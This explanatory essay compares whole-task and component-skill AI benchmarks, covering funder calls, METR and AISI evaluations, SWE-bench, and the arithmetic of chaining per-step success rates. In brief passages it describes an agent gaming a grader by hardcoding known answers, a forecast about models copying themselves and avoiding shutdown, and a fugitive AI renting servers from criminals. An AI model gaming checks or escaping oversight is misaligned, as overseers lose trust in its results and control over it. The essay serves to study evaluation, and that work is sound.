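# Whole-task tests and component-skill tests of AI: which inform risk judgments and which become training targets

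## The claim and where it comes from

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and government institutes and independent evaluators run benchmarks to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Many benchmarks test one ability at a time, such as answering questions about laboratory methods or solving short programming exercises. Fewer give the system an entire job, such as breaking into a computer network or finishing a software project that a client would pay for.

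Some funders and evaluators think the field should focus on tests of entire jobs, at least where the job has large consequences. They think such tests inform judgments about risk, whereas tests of isolated skills mainly give developers something to train on. This view combines several claims, which different people made for different reasons, and one can accept some without accepting all of them. Separating them requires a few terms.

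### The terms, on one small task

Suppose a shop uses a short program to add up each day's sales, but the program mistakenly leaves out the last sale. A tester could use this mistake to test an AI system in more than one way.

The quickest test is to show the program to a language model (an AI system that produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) and ask which of four lines contains the mistake. This is a component-skill test, which measures one ability that a larger task requires. Here the larger task is correcting the shop's accounts, and finding the faulty line is only part of it.

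A more demanding version starts where the shopkeeper would. The tester tells the model that the daily totals do not match the cash in the till and gives it access to the shop's computer. The model has to work out that the program is at fault, find the mistake, repair it and check the repair. A model that only writes text cannot do this on its own, so the tester connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file, then a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. This combination of model, tools and loop is an agent. A whole-task test (many authors say "end-to-end") runs from a realistic starting point to the outcome that matters, with the system choosing and linking the steps.

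A grader then decides whether the attempt succeeded. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. For the shop, a program would be enough. It would run the repaired code on three past days for which the tester knows the right totals, and compare the answers. Such a grader is easy to run, but an agent could pass without fixing the mistake by writing the three known totals into the code. A capable agent could also fail, for instance because the test computer lacks software that the shop's computer has. Both are failures of construct validity, which is how closely a score tracks the property the tester wants to measure.

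A developer can also use the same materials to train a model by restoring the shop's files to their original state, letting the model attempt the repair a hundred times, having the grader mark every attempt, and adjusting the model towards the attempts that passed. This is reinforcement learning (RL). A training environment is a task, a resettable workspace and an automatic grader, packaged so that a model can learn from them by RL, though a developer can also use the package as a test. If the task and its solution were in the text the model learned from, the model may score higher simply by recalling the answer, which researchers call contamination.

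### The 2023 call for agent benchmarks

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, stated the preference for whole tasks clearly in two calls for proposals. Ajeya Cotra announced the earlier one on November 10, 2023, in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, alongside a companion call for other research on the effects of language models.

Experts at the time disagreed about the future of language models. Some expected agents built on them to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Others thought narrow benchmarks and anecdotes greatly overstated the models' abilities, and expected a modest effect on a few industries. In the call, Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks could not settle the matter. Most measured how accurately a chatbot answered self-contained questions. Of the few that tested agents, some used text adventures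 or video games, whose connection to the real world is debatable. Most of the rest used errands such as retrieving a simple piece of information from a website. Even a perfect score on these errands would not show how close an agent was to doing anything more consequential.

The funder had some evidence for this beyond its own impression. In late 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together subject experts and practised forecasters to debate catastrophic risks. The most concerned third of participants gave a median 7.5% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected the best scores by 2030 to be about 87% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and about 89% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. Because they predicted the same scores, seeing those scores would give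 neither group a reason to move towards the other's view of the risk.

The participants' shared forecasts of skill scores were also too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later review of the tournament, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers reported that language models had scored significantly higher on both tests than participants anticipated. The participants' real disagreement was about something other than these scores.

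Participants in a follow-up exercise forecast whether an evaluation group would conclude by 2030 that the best models could devise strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The concerned group's median forecast was 28.3% and the sceptical group's was 1%, but the sceptics became more worried when they supposed that the answer was yes. Open Philanthropy called this preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic tests can change minds. "Preliminary" seems right, because the question concerned an evaluator's overall verdict, which involves a lot of judgment, and people might find it easier to dispute a score on a particular benchmark.

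Open Philanthropy then set out what it wanted from a benchmark under three headings, which it called the "three Cs".

The 2023 call put construct validity first, a term from psychological testing for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, if researchers measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, someone with low well-being might score high by giving the socially desirable answer. The funder wanted to measure how much impact agents would soon have on the real world, so it favoured tasks that come up in an actual profession or in causing actual harm, such as stealing someone's identity. It allowed games but held them to a higher bar, because there is no obvious way to convert a given strength at chess into a given effect on the world, and sceptics and enthusiasts would interpret the same result differently. In the slides for its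 webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the funder said more bluntly that everyone should agree that a high score implies a real-world capability.

The funder also required the hardest tasks to be consequential, meaning that completing them in the real world would have large economic effects or cause serious harm. Its example was technology executive Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to test an AI system by asking it to make a million dollars. A benchmark could also qualify with somewhat less demanding tasks, if the hardest would take a typical expert in a fairly common and well-paid profession a few hours or more.

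Finally, performance should rise along a continuous scale. Scores on several benchmarks had jumped from below 10% to above 50% in a short time, and a test with such sudden jumps gives poor warning. Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not know how to guarantee smooth progress, but suggested that graders could award partial credit and test designers could build easier tasks that copy the steps of a hard one. In one earlier experiment, researchers had an agent built on GPT-4 try to trick a volunteer into giving up a password. The agent researched the target online, wrote a reasonable email, and made a visually unconvincing copy of a login page. Each of those steps could become a separate small task.

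As this last suggestion shows, Open Philanthropy accepted some component-skill tests. It expected most tasks in a suite to be shorter and simpler than the most consequential one, and some could be isolated steps. But it didn't want a suite made only of steps, because no task would then connect a score to an outcome in the world. It was stricter about format, and proposals to test a bare language model on text questions were ineligible. It was also willing to give up conveniences such as low running costs and objective scoring to get the three Cs.

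By July 26, 2024, when the call closed, Open Philanthropy had funded $25 million in grants. The grants covered both dangerous abilities and ordinary paid work. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,077,350 for a New York University project to build a benchmark of agents' abilities in cyber operations. It also backed at least two software-engineering benchmarks, recommending $1,045,620 for Karthik Narasimhan's team at Princeton University and $739,866 for Koushik Sen's team at the University of California, Berkeley. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for grants Open Philanthropy recommends, dates the Princeton award to May 2024 (*Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*) and the Berkeley award to August 2024 (*University of California, Berkeley — Software Engineering Benchmark*). Sen's team planned to use a framework called Repository2Environment, which, judging by its name,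 turns code repositories into workspaces for agents. Such workspaces are also among the things developers need for RL.

### What the 2025 call added

By early 2025, companies and governments had begun to base decisions on test results. Sixteen AI companies had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In a popular form of commitment, a developer promises to strengthen its safeguards or pause if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Such a promise depends on how well a test can detect that level. In its new *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations, Open Philanthropy worried that existing tests were not mature enough for this role.

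Open Philanthropy's main complaint was that the tests could give strong evidence that a dangerous capability is absent (ruling a risk out) but not that it is present (ruling a risk in). It cited its colleague Luca Righetti, who had argued that we can be confident a model is safe if it fails the current tests, but cannot be sure it is dangerous if it passes.

The asymmetry follows from what a component skill is. Suppose that an attacker cannot make a weapon without knowing how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. A model that knows nothing about failed procedures then cannot guide the attacker through the whole project, so a low score is reassuring. A high score removes one obstacle and leaves the others untested. Component-skill tests are thus informative in one direction, and someone who mainly wants reassurance about weak models may need nothing more. The trouble starts when models pass.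 (Even the reassurance has conditions. The skill must really be necessary, and the tester must have drawn out the best performance of which the model is capable.)

A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model by the AI company Anthropic, had matched or exceeded human performance in two of the five categories that Open Philanthropy counted in LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology research skills. The funder now classed LAB-Bench as a partial test because it covered designing protocols, reading tables and figures, and multi-step cloning scenarios, but did not directly test whether a model could assist with biology research from start to finish. It made a similar point about Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that measured a precursor of catastrophic cyber capability but did not directly test, for example, the discovery of the most valuable unknown software flaws. These limits were somewhat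 awkward for Open Philanthropy, which had asked for tests of consequential whole tasks in its 2023 call and gave both benchmarks as examples of successful work from that call. British and American government institutes had used them to test models before release.

The funder's 2025 criteria were tighter. It preferred tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of general precursors. For example, it considered a test of offensive hacking better than a test of programming, and a test of the steps where attackers get held back better still. In cybersecurity, it particularly wanted benchmarks that cover the entire "kill chain", the sequence of stages from choosing a target to achieving the attack's purpose. Besides hacking, the capabilities it named were AI research, rapid mastery of unfamiliar adversarial settings, and abilities that would help a system undermine human oversight.

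Its account of construct validity also includes the condition that separates whole-task tests from collections of skills. Tests of discrete subtasks help tell weak systems apart, but a high score should require the system to identify the necessary subtasks, determine how they relate, and "chain them together without supervision". In the shop example, an agent that repairs the faulty line after a tester has pointed to the right file would earn some credit, but only an agent that found and repaired the line starting from the shopkeeper's complaint could earn a top mark.

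The funder also wanted harder tasks than in 2023, when a few hours of a typical expert's time had been enough. It now thought the right tasks would probably challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. It pointed to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best models scored below 2% on it at release, and OpenAI soon afterwards reported 25% for its model o3.

Open Philanthropy said that, beyond meeting these criteria, an evaluator would probably need adversarial testing, testing after release and close work with specialists in the relevant field to rule in a catastrophe. It added that even all of this might not be enough.

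### The argument as four premises

Neither call contains the full claim that whole-task tests inform risk judgments while component-skill tests become training targets, so the argument below is a reconstruction.

1. Scores on whole tasks say more about risk or real-world impact than scores on component skills.
2. Developers can train directly on component-skill tests.
3. Developers cannot train as easily on whole-task tests.
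4. Money for measurement should therefore favour whole tasks.

The premise that whole-task scores are more informative about risk is the one that can be traced to specific sources. Open Philanthropy asserted it in both calls. Beth Barnes, co-founder and head of research at METR, an organisation that designs tests of dangerous AI capabilities, explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview with Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. She thinks it is hard to know in advance which skill is holding a model back, so METR starts from a threat model, a story of how something very bad might happen, and turns the activities it would require of the AI into tasks. Testing a supposedly crucial skill directly invites two errors. The first is assuming that models resemble people. A medical exam is a decent guide to how good a doctor a person will be, but a much worse guide for a model, which has a different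 profile of strengths. The second is choosing test material for convenience. Researchers tend to use material that they can label quickly or copy from the internet, which selects against whatever models find hard, so models often master the test before they can do the real task.

Barnes still saw a use for component-skill tests. The most faithful proxy for a threat might be a task that takes weeks and costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing, so nobody can run many of them. She told Filan that she would like to work down from such tasks to shorter ones, and ideally to a cheap set of questions about the decisive steps. METR had tried to build such a set, found it hard, and moved on. Her version of the premise is therefore mostly about the order of work, with the link to the whole task established before the cheap test is used. Open Philanthropy also allowed for this possibility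 in 2025, when it offered to fund research into whether simple measures can predict complex abilities.

Realistic tests may not bring the two camps together. In a discussion of tests of AI research ability, METR (2025) reported that significant disagreement remained over what the measurements imply. Some experts think automating AI research would transform the economy, while others doubt the effect would be so dramatic. A test can have excellent construct validity for research ability without showing what happens once machines have that ability.

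The two premises about training are much harder to trace. In 2023, Open Philanthropy remarked in a footnote that it was concentrating on realism and on the size of the impact, and "less explicitly on issues like data contamination". It did not argue that question-answering tests are bad because developers train on them. Its worry about speeding up AI development concerned the agent benchmarks it was proposing to fund. After a process that included a survey of AI safety researchers, it judged that the benefits outweighed this risk. The webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, noted that builders could in some cases keep a benchmark unreleased. By 2025, Open Philanthropy was asking for guidance on how to publish results without "turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets", meaning scores that developers deliberately try to raise. This request suggests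 it was not convinced that tests of dangerous tasks resist such use.

The claim that the two kinds of test differ in how readily they become training targets appears mostly in informal remarks. One of the few on record is a comment by Jonathan Uesato, a respondent to the 2023 survey. He favoured funding benchmarks of real-world capability, and was even more confident about evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which he described as more focused on safety, less ambiguous to interpret and "less directly aligned with advancing overall capabilities". He wrote this in a few lines in a free-text box and gave no evidence for it there.

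More importantly, Uesato compared tests of dangerous abilities with tests of generally useful ones, which is a different distinction because each group contains both whole tasks and component skills. A set of questions about handling viruses tests a component skill in a dangerous field, while a paid software project is a harmless whole task. The likely reason a dangerous-capability test would attract less training effort is that few customers will pay for the ability. If so, the virus questions are somewhat protected from becoming a training target and the software project is not, regardless of which one is a whole task. Cyberattack falls between the two groups, since much of what an attacker does is also skilled programming.

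SWE-bench, a test built from real software tasks, later became the pattern for RL training environments. This counts most directly against the premise that developers cannot train as easily on whole-task tests. It doesn't refute the other premises, that realistic software tasks are better evidence of impact than programming quizzes and that developers train on the quizzes.

Even if developers can train on whole tasks too, funding whole-task tests could still be justified, because better information about risk might be worth paying for on its own. But a realistic test may also give developers realistic practice, and practice on a complete piece of valuable work could well advance AI more than practice on a quiz. A funder would then have to weigh the information about risk against how much the test speeds up development.

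## What counts as a whole task and what counts as a component skill

Scope, realism and consequence are separate properties of a test. Scope is how much of the path from start to outcome the test covers, realism is how closely its setting matches the world, and consequence is what success would bring about in the real world. People who argue for whole-task tests usually picture a test with all three, such as one where an agent breaks into a company's network. That test would cover a long chain of steps in a setting much like a real company, and the same attack on a real company would do serious damage. But a test can have one property without the others. Repairing the shop's accounts, for example, is a whole task, yet nobody would judge a catastrophic risk by it.

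### How to judge each property

To judge how much of a task a test covers, a reader can list the steps someone would take to reach the outcome of interest, starting where that person would really start. The test covers the steps the tester leaves to the system and omits any that the tester did in advance or that would come after grading. A test also omits the links between steps if it poses each step as a separate exercise with a correct starting point, because an error in one exercise cannot spoil the next the way it would in real work.

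What the tester does in advance can be the hard part. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, describe an employee who has to determine the official service dates of some staff after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some of these sources may conflict. A test that put the right facts in the prompt would leave only the calculation. The same team had a language model read the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks, looking for organisational conditions such as scattered information or a need for approval. Only 23% claimed to include any. (Barres and Barton work at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training and test material, so they have some interest in the gap.)

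How long a task takes is a poor guide to whether it is a whole task or a component skill. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) classifies tests partly by whether the task would take a person days or weeks, which indicates how demanding a test is. But a mathematician can spend a month on one step of a proof, and booking a train ticket is a whole task that takes a few minutes.

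The consequence of a test task is the effect its real counterpart would have. For a simulated attack, this is what the same attack would do to a real company. One success is enough to matter for some tasks, but for most paid work the effect comes from repetition. Correcting one invoice is worth very little, but a system that could cheaply correct any invoice might change a profession. Judging consequence therefore means considering both what one success would do and what would happen if anyone could buy the same success thousands of times.

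Open Philanthropy asked applicants to keep differences between their tests and the real environment to a minimum. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) includes a simple check of whether a person would really use a model in the way being tested. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) lists more specific differences. In METR's own tasks, no other autonomous agents were at work, few tasks required careful use of a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely ruined the attempt. Real tasks also often take place while conditions are changing. Evaluators can check a new test for each of these differences.

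A narrow test can still be realistic. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend making a test as realistic as possible even when it covers one very narrow ability. Activities with serious consequences are often harder to test realistically. Barnes of METR told Filan that an activity loses some of its real-world properties when testers turn it into something they can run repeatedly, partly because they cannot let a model commit crimes. One activity she had considered was finding criminal groups that would rent servers to a fugitive AI. Testers have to simulate most of that, but they can let an agent do harmless work in the real world.

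### Seven tests, classified

In the table's capture-the-flag puzzles, the system has to exploit a security weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The simulated network attack is The Last Ones, a 32-step exercise by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory study, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use language models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

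| Test | Outcome of interest | Scope | Consequence of real success | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice virology question | A person makes a dangerous virus | Very narrow: one piece of knowledge | Little by itself, but possibly catastrophic if this knowledge was the last obstacle | Low: an expert has framed the problem and listed the possible answers |
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | An attacker takes over an organisation's systems | Narrow: one target, which the tester chose | Usually small, but large if the same weakness exists in important software | Medium: real techniques on a target prepared for the exercise |
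| Simulated network attack | An attacker takes over a company's network | Broad: reconnaissance to takeover, with network access supplied | Serious damage to the company | Medium: linked computers, but no active defenders |
| Novice in a laboratory with AI help | A novice makes a dangerous virus | Medium: several essential steps, which participants carry out separately | Catastrophic with a dangerous virus | High for the handling and equipment, lower for the setting |
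| GitHub issue from SWE-bench | A patch resolves the issue | Complete, or nearly so | Small for one patch, large across an industry | Fairly high: real code and a real report, but no colleagues |
| Freelance project | A client accepts the work and pays | Nearly complete if the test runs from the client's brief to the client's verdict | The price of the job, or large effects across a profession | High with a real brief and files, lower if the agent cannot question the client |
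| Simulated business run for profit | The business makes money over time | Complete if the agent makes every decision | Small for one shop, large if the profits can grow or others can copy the method | Low to medium: a program stands in for customers and suppliers |

The laboratory study is unusual because people worked with real equipment but did not carry out an unbroken sequence of steps. Participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and nobody taught them the techniques. But Hong and colleagues excluded buying materials and setting up a laboratory. They also supplied ready-made DNA for the virus-production task, so a participant who had assembled the wrong DNA earlier could still succeed. The participant linked the steps, with the model as an adviser, so the study tested a person and a model together.

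A test can become more realistic without changing the job or its importance. In a business test included in Kapoor and colleagues' survey, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model manage a small office shop with real customers, stock and money. Managing a simulated shop of the same size would be the same job, with the same importance, but less realistic.

Scope and realism can also be hard to separate. AISI's simulated network lacks active defenders, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. This could be called a less realistic setting or a test that omits the step of avoiding detection. The table lists it under realism, but recording the omission matters more than how it is labeled. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders.

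### One GitHub issue, two answers

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain code. The AI system receives an issue, usually a report of a fault or a request for a feature, together with the project's complete code. Issues average 195 words, while the projects average about 438,000 lines. The system must return a patch, a file of changes to the code. The human solutions change about 33 lines on average, so finding the right place is a large part of the work. A program then applies the patch and runs the project's tests. At least one test failed before the human solution and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that existing features still work.

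A SWE-bench problem is a whole task if the outcome of interest is a patch that resolves the issue. But a tester can narrow the task without changing the issue or the grader. In the original experiments, Claude 2, the best model tested, resolved 1.96% of the issues when a search program chose which files it would read. It resolved 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human solution had edited, and 5.9% when they also hid most of the code that the solution had left unchanged. Results from the same benchmark can therefore differ in how much of the task they test.

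If the outcome of interest is a software engineer's job, the same test covers one component of it. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 projects. They kept only changes that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue and that altered the test files. After checking that the tests ran properly, they had 2,294 tasks. This selection makes automatic grading possible, but it also means that every issue called for a change to the code and that someone had already found an acceptable one. An engineer can't assume either, and she also has to decide which issues deserve her time, ask users what they meant, persuade colleagues to accept her solution and deal with whatever it breaks later.

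Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested one of these missing decisions, whether the code needs changing at all. Every engineer faces this decision, but the original benchmark never tests it. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version that human engineers had checked, and applied the correct solution before the agent began. This imitates an out-of-date bug report, so the agent should leave the working code alone. Agents made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the problem first, and to stop if there was nothing to fix, reduced the unnecessary changes but also made them more likely to leave code alone when an earlier repair had been inadequate.

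Finding a faulty line of code is part of writing a patch, which is part of an engineer's job, which is part of running a software company. Nothing in the work itself marks one of these levels as the whole task, so the choice depends on the outcome someone cares about.

### Does this empty the distinction?

One might object that if wholeness depends on the outcome of interest, any test can qualify as a whole-task test. A quiz writer could say that the outcome of interest is a correct answer, which would make the quiz a whole task. A funder who asked for whole-task tests would then not have ruled out any test.

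This complaint is fair when someone uses the phrase without naming an outcome. But evaluators usually test for a reason, such as a threat they fear or a job they expect AI to take over, and that reason determines the outcome. Once they have stated the outcome, which steps lead to it is a factual matter that the quiz author cannot change by choosing a more convenient definition.

Gekker and colleagues give a procedure for this in security. The evaluator first identifies the decision the test will inform, then the threat, then a specific scenario in which the threat comes true. The evaluator uses the scenario to work out which abilities would make a critical difference to the attacker, and sets the level at which each becomes dangerous. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The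 official is worried only about developers who already work there. Moving from one computer to another inside the network is therefore a critical ability, but researching the target from outside is not, because an employee already knows the place.

How we should classify The Last Ones also depends on the threat. AISI gives the agent access to the network at the start, so the test leaves out how an outsider would first get in. If the attacker is an employee, the test begins about where the attack would. Its realism would still need separate attention, because it uses a company network rather than a power station.

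Whether the AI or a human has to link the steps also depends on the stated threat. Some capture-the-flag benchmarks can record whether an agent solves a puzzle alone or how often it completes each subtask. Gekker and colleagues suggest using the unaided result when the concern is an AI acting independently, and the subtask results when the concern is an AI helping a human attacker. A capable attacker may need help with only one subtask, so the component-skill result could be more relevant to that threat.

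People can still disagree about which threat or job matters. An evaluator who chooses the outcome after seeing the scores could make almost any test look like a whole-task test. For a similar reason, Gekker and colleagues want experts to decide what counts as a dangerous level during test design, before there are any results.

### Trivial wholes and critical components

A whole task can be trivial. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent had to write and sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and see the app through review. This was a complete task in a real setting, but one more simple app matters little. The result is important mainly because agents could repeat the task many times, and the team advised app stores to prepare for spam submissions.

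Lacking a single component skill can be all that prevents an attacker from causing a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack requires five steps in sequence, and that the attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four and a 1% chance of completing the fifth. The chance of completing the attack is about 0.7%. If an AI system raises the chance at the fifth step to 90%, the total rises to about 59%. If it instead makes one of the first four steps certain, the total stays at about 0.7%. We would therefore learn more about the risk from this attacker by testing whether AI helps with the fifth step than by testing whether it helps with the other four.

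It is hard to predict which component skill will be the bottleneck in a whole task. Researchers planning the laboratory study expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. This was much easier than expected, and more than half of the participants without AI help managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested. A test of cell growing alone would have seemed well chosen beforehand but would have measured a lesser obstacle.

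Broad tests can hide a bottleneck too. AISI's Cooling Tower exercise simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in sections of ordinary computing and failed to complete it. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, and later reported that a newer version of the same model completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts.

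## How well component scores predict success on whole tasks

Without running the whole task, an evaluator must estimate a system's chance of completing it from component scores. The simplest way is to multiply the chances of success at each step. If a task has n steps and the system has the same chance p of succeeding at each one, its chance of completing the task is p^n, provided that failures are independent and any single failure ruins the attempt.

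The table applies this formula to 32 steps, the number in AISI's simulated network attack. The last column gives the longest task the system would have at least an even chance of completing.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Longest task with at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 13 steps |
| 97.9% | about 50% | 32 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 68 steps |
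| 99.9% | 97% | 692 steps |

On a task of 32 steps, raising the skill score from 95% to 99% raises success on the whole task from 19% to 72%. The system then fails one step in 100 instead of one in 20, so most attempts contain no failures, whereas before most contained at least one.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this formula to argue that short tests can make AI progress look slower than it is. If p is the chance of success on each step, setting p^H equal to s gives H = ln(s) / ln(p), the task length at which the chance of success falls to s. When p is close to 1, halving the failure rate roughly doubles H. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would barely show on a skill test, but it increases the longest task with at least an even chance of success from 68 steps to 138.

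The same arithmetic makes it hard to predict success on long tasks from skill tests, even when the formula holds exactly. Suppose a system answers 196 of 200 questions correctly. Its score is 98%, but with so few questions, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to 99%. Its chance of completing a task of 32 such steps could then be anywhere from about 19% to more than 70%.

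### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's results for agents on 170 tasks, including software engineering and cybersecurity. The data did not divide the tasks into steps, so Ord used METR's estimates of how many minutes each task would take a person. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of these minutes, a constant hazard rate like that of radioactive decay.

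If Ord's hypothesis is right, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should also be about 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

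People fit the pattern less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would give a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks. Their actual rate was above 20%.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord revised his hypothesis that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing at the next moment, stays constant throughout a task. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, with an extra parameter for how the hazard rate changes. A value of 1 means the rate stays constant, and a lower value means it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents do better on very long tasks than his original hypothesis implied, and worse on short ones.

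But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It would complete 63% of ten-minute tasks and 47% of twenty-minute tasks. If the failure rate were the same on every task, 63% at ten minutes would imply 39% at twenty. The agent seems to become more reliable as it works, but its failure rate is constant within each task, and most of its successes on the longer tasks come from the easier half. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

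Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that curves like METR's cannot establish whether an agent's hazard rate is constant during a task, and proposed testing this with repeated attempts at the same task. If the rate is constant, an imaginary agent that succeeds on 47% of twenty-minute tasks would also succeed twice in a row on a ten-minute task 47% of the time. If failure became less likely as a task went on, the agent would be more likely to complete one twenty-minute task than to complete a ten-minute task twice.

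Zhao did not find clear evidence of this in METR's data for any agent. For each of the five most capable agents in METR's older data release, the evidence suggested that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on. The newer release was less consistent, and Zhao found no clear result for any leading agent when using only tasks on which METR had timed people. Longer tasks could also be harder per minute, which would look the same in this analysis. The work is a single-author preprint, and Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting, so it is probably best to treat the direction of the effect as unknown.

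This uncertainty matters most for anyone who needs high reliability. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but their estimates of the longest task an agent can complete with a 99% success rate differ by a factor of 20.

### An experiment with one easy step

Sinha's team avoided the mixture problem by making every step the same. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond what the model was given.

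All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this part of the experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99%, it would have had an even chance of getting through 68 turns without one. Sinha and colleagues also found that models were much more accurate when they only looked up numbers, or only added them, than when they did both, so testing the two skills separately would have overestimated success even on a single step.

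Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To test whether this was because the conversation was getting longer or because the models were reacting to their own mistakes, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy still fell somewhat, but hardly at all for the largest models. When the researchers inserted errors, accuracy fell further, and making the models larger did not help. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a conversation full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another one.

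This did not happen with models trained by RL to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, so a constant chance of success per step may be a better approximation for them.

The researchers also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in a single turn while still getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Applying the formula in reverse gives a success rate of about 99.99% per addition for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude. A quiz made of single additions would need many thousands of questions to separate the two models, though one could do a task five times as long as the other. (The numbers can be added in any order, so this is only an approximation to a sequence of steps.)

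Sinha's team says that doing well on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Their scoring also gave no credit to a model that made a mistake and then corrected it.

### Related failures, repairs and blocked steps

Some of the ways real tasks depart from the formula make success more likely than it implies. For example, failures often have a common cause. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of steps because it understands 19 of every 20 computer systems perfectly and the remaining one not at all. If each task uses only one system, the agent will complete 95% of 32-step tasks, not 19%. METR's data provide limited evidence of this pattern. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's observation that an agent's repeated attempts at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. The agents seem to have been able to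 do some tasks and not others, rather than failing at random.

Component scores set limits on the chance of completing a whole task, even when we don't know how failures at different steps are related. The chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the chances of failing at each step. With 32 steps at 99%, that sum is 32%, so the chance of completing the task is at least 68%. It is also at most 99%, because the agent must get through every step. With 32 steps at 95%, the sum is more than 100%, so the chance of completing the task could be anywhere from zero to 95%. Component scores therefore narrow the range much more when they are very high. Even then, the limits hold only if the scores come from the steps as they occur in the real task, including any problems left by earlier steps.

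An agent that can repair its mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts. Suppose it succeeds at 95% of steps on the first try, notices 80% of its failures and can try each of those steps once more. Its chance of getting past a step rises to 98.8%, and its chance of completing 32 steps rises from 19% to 68%. A quiz that accepts one answer per question does not measure this ability. But some tasks don't allow a second try. A programmer can usually run the code again, while an attacker who sets off an alarm may not get another chance.

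A single very hard step can make the average score overstate an agent's chance of completing the whole task. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of passing each of 31 steps and a 10% chance of passing the remaining one. Its average is 96%, which would give it a 29% chance of completing the task if every step were equally hard. Its actual chance is 7%. An evaluator should therefore multiply the separate scores rather than use their average.

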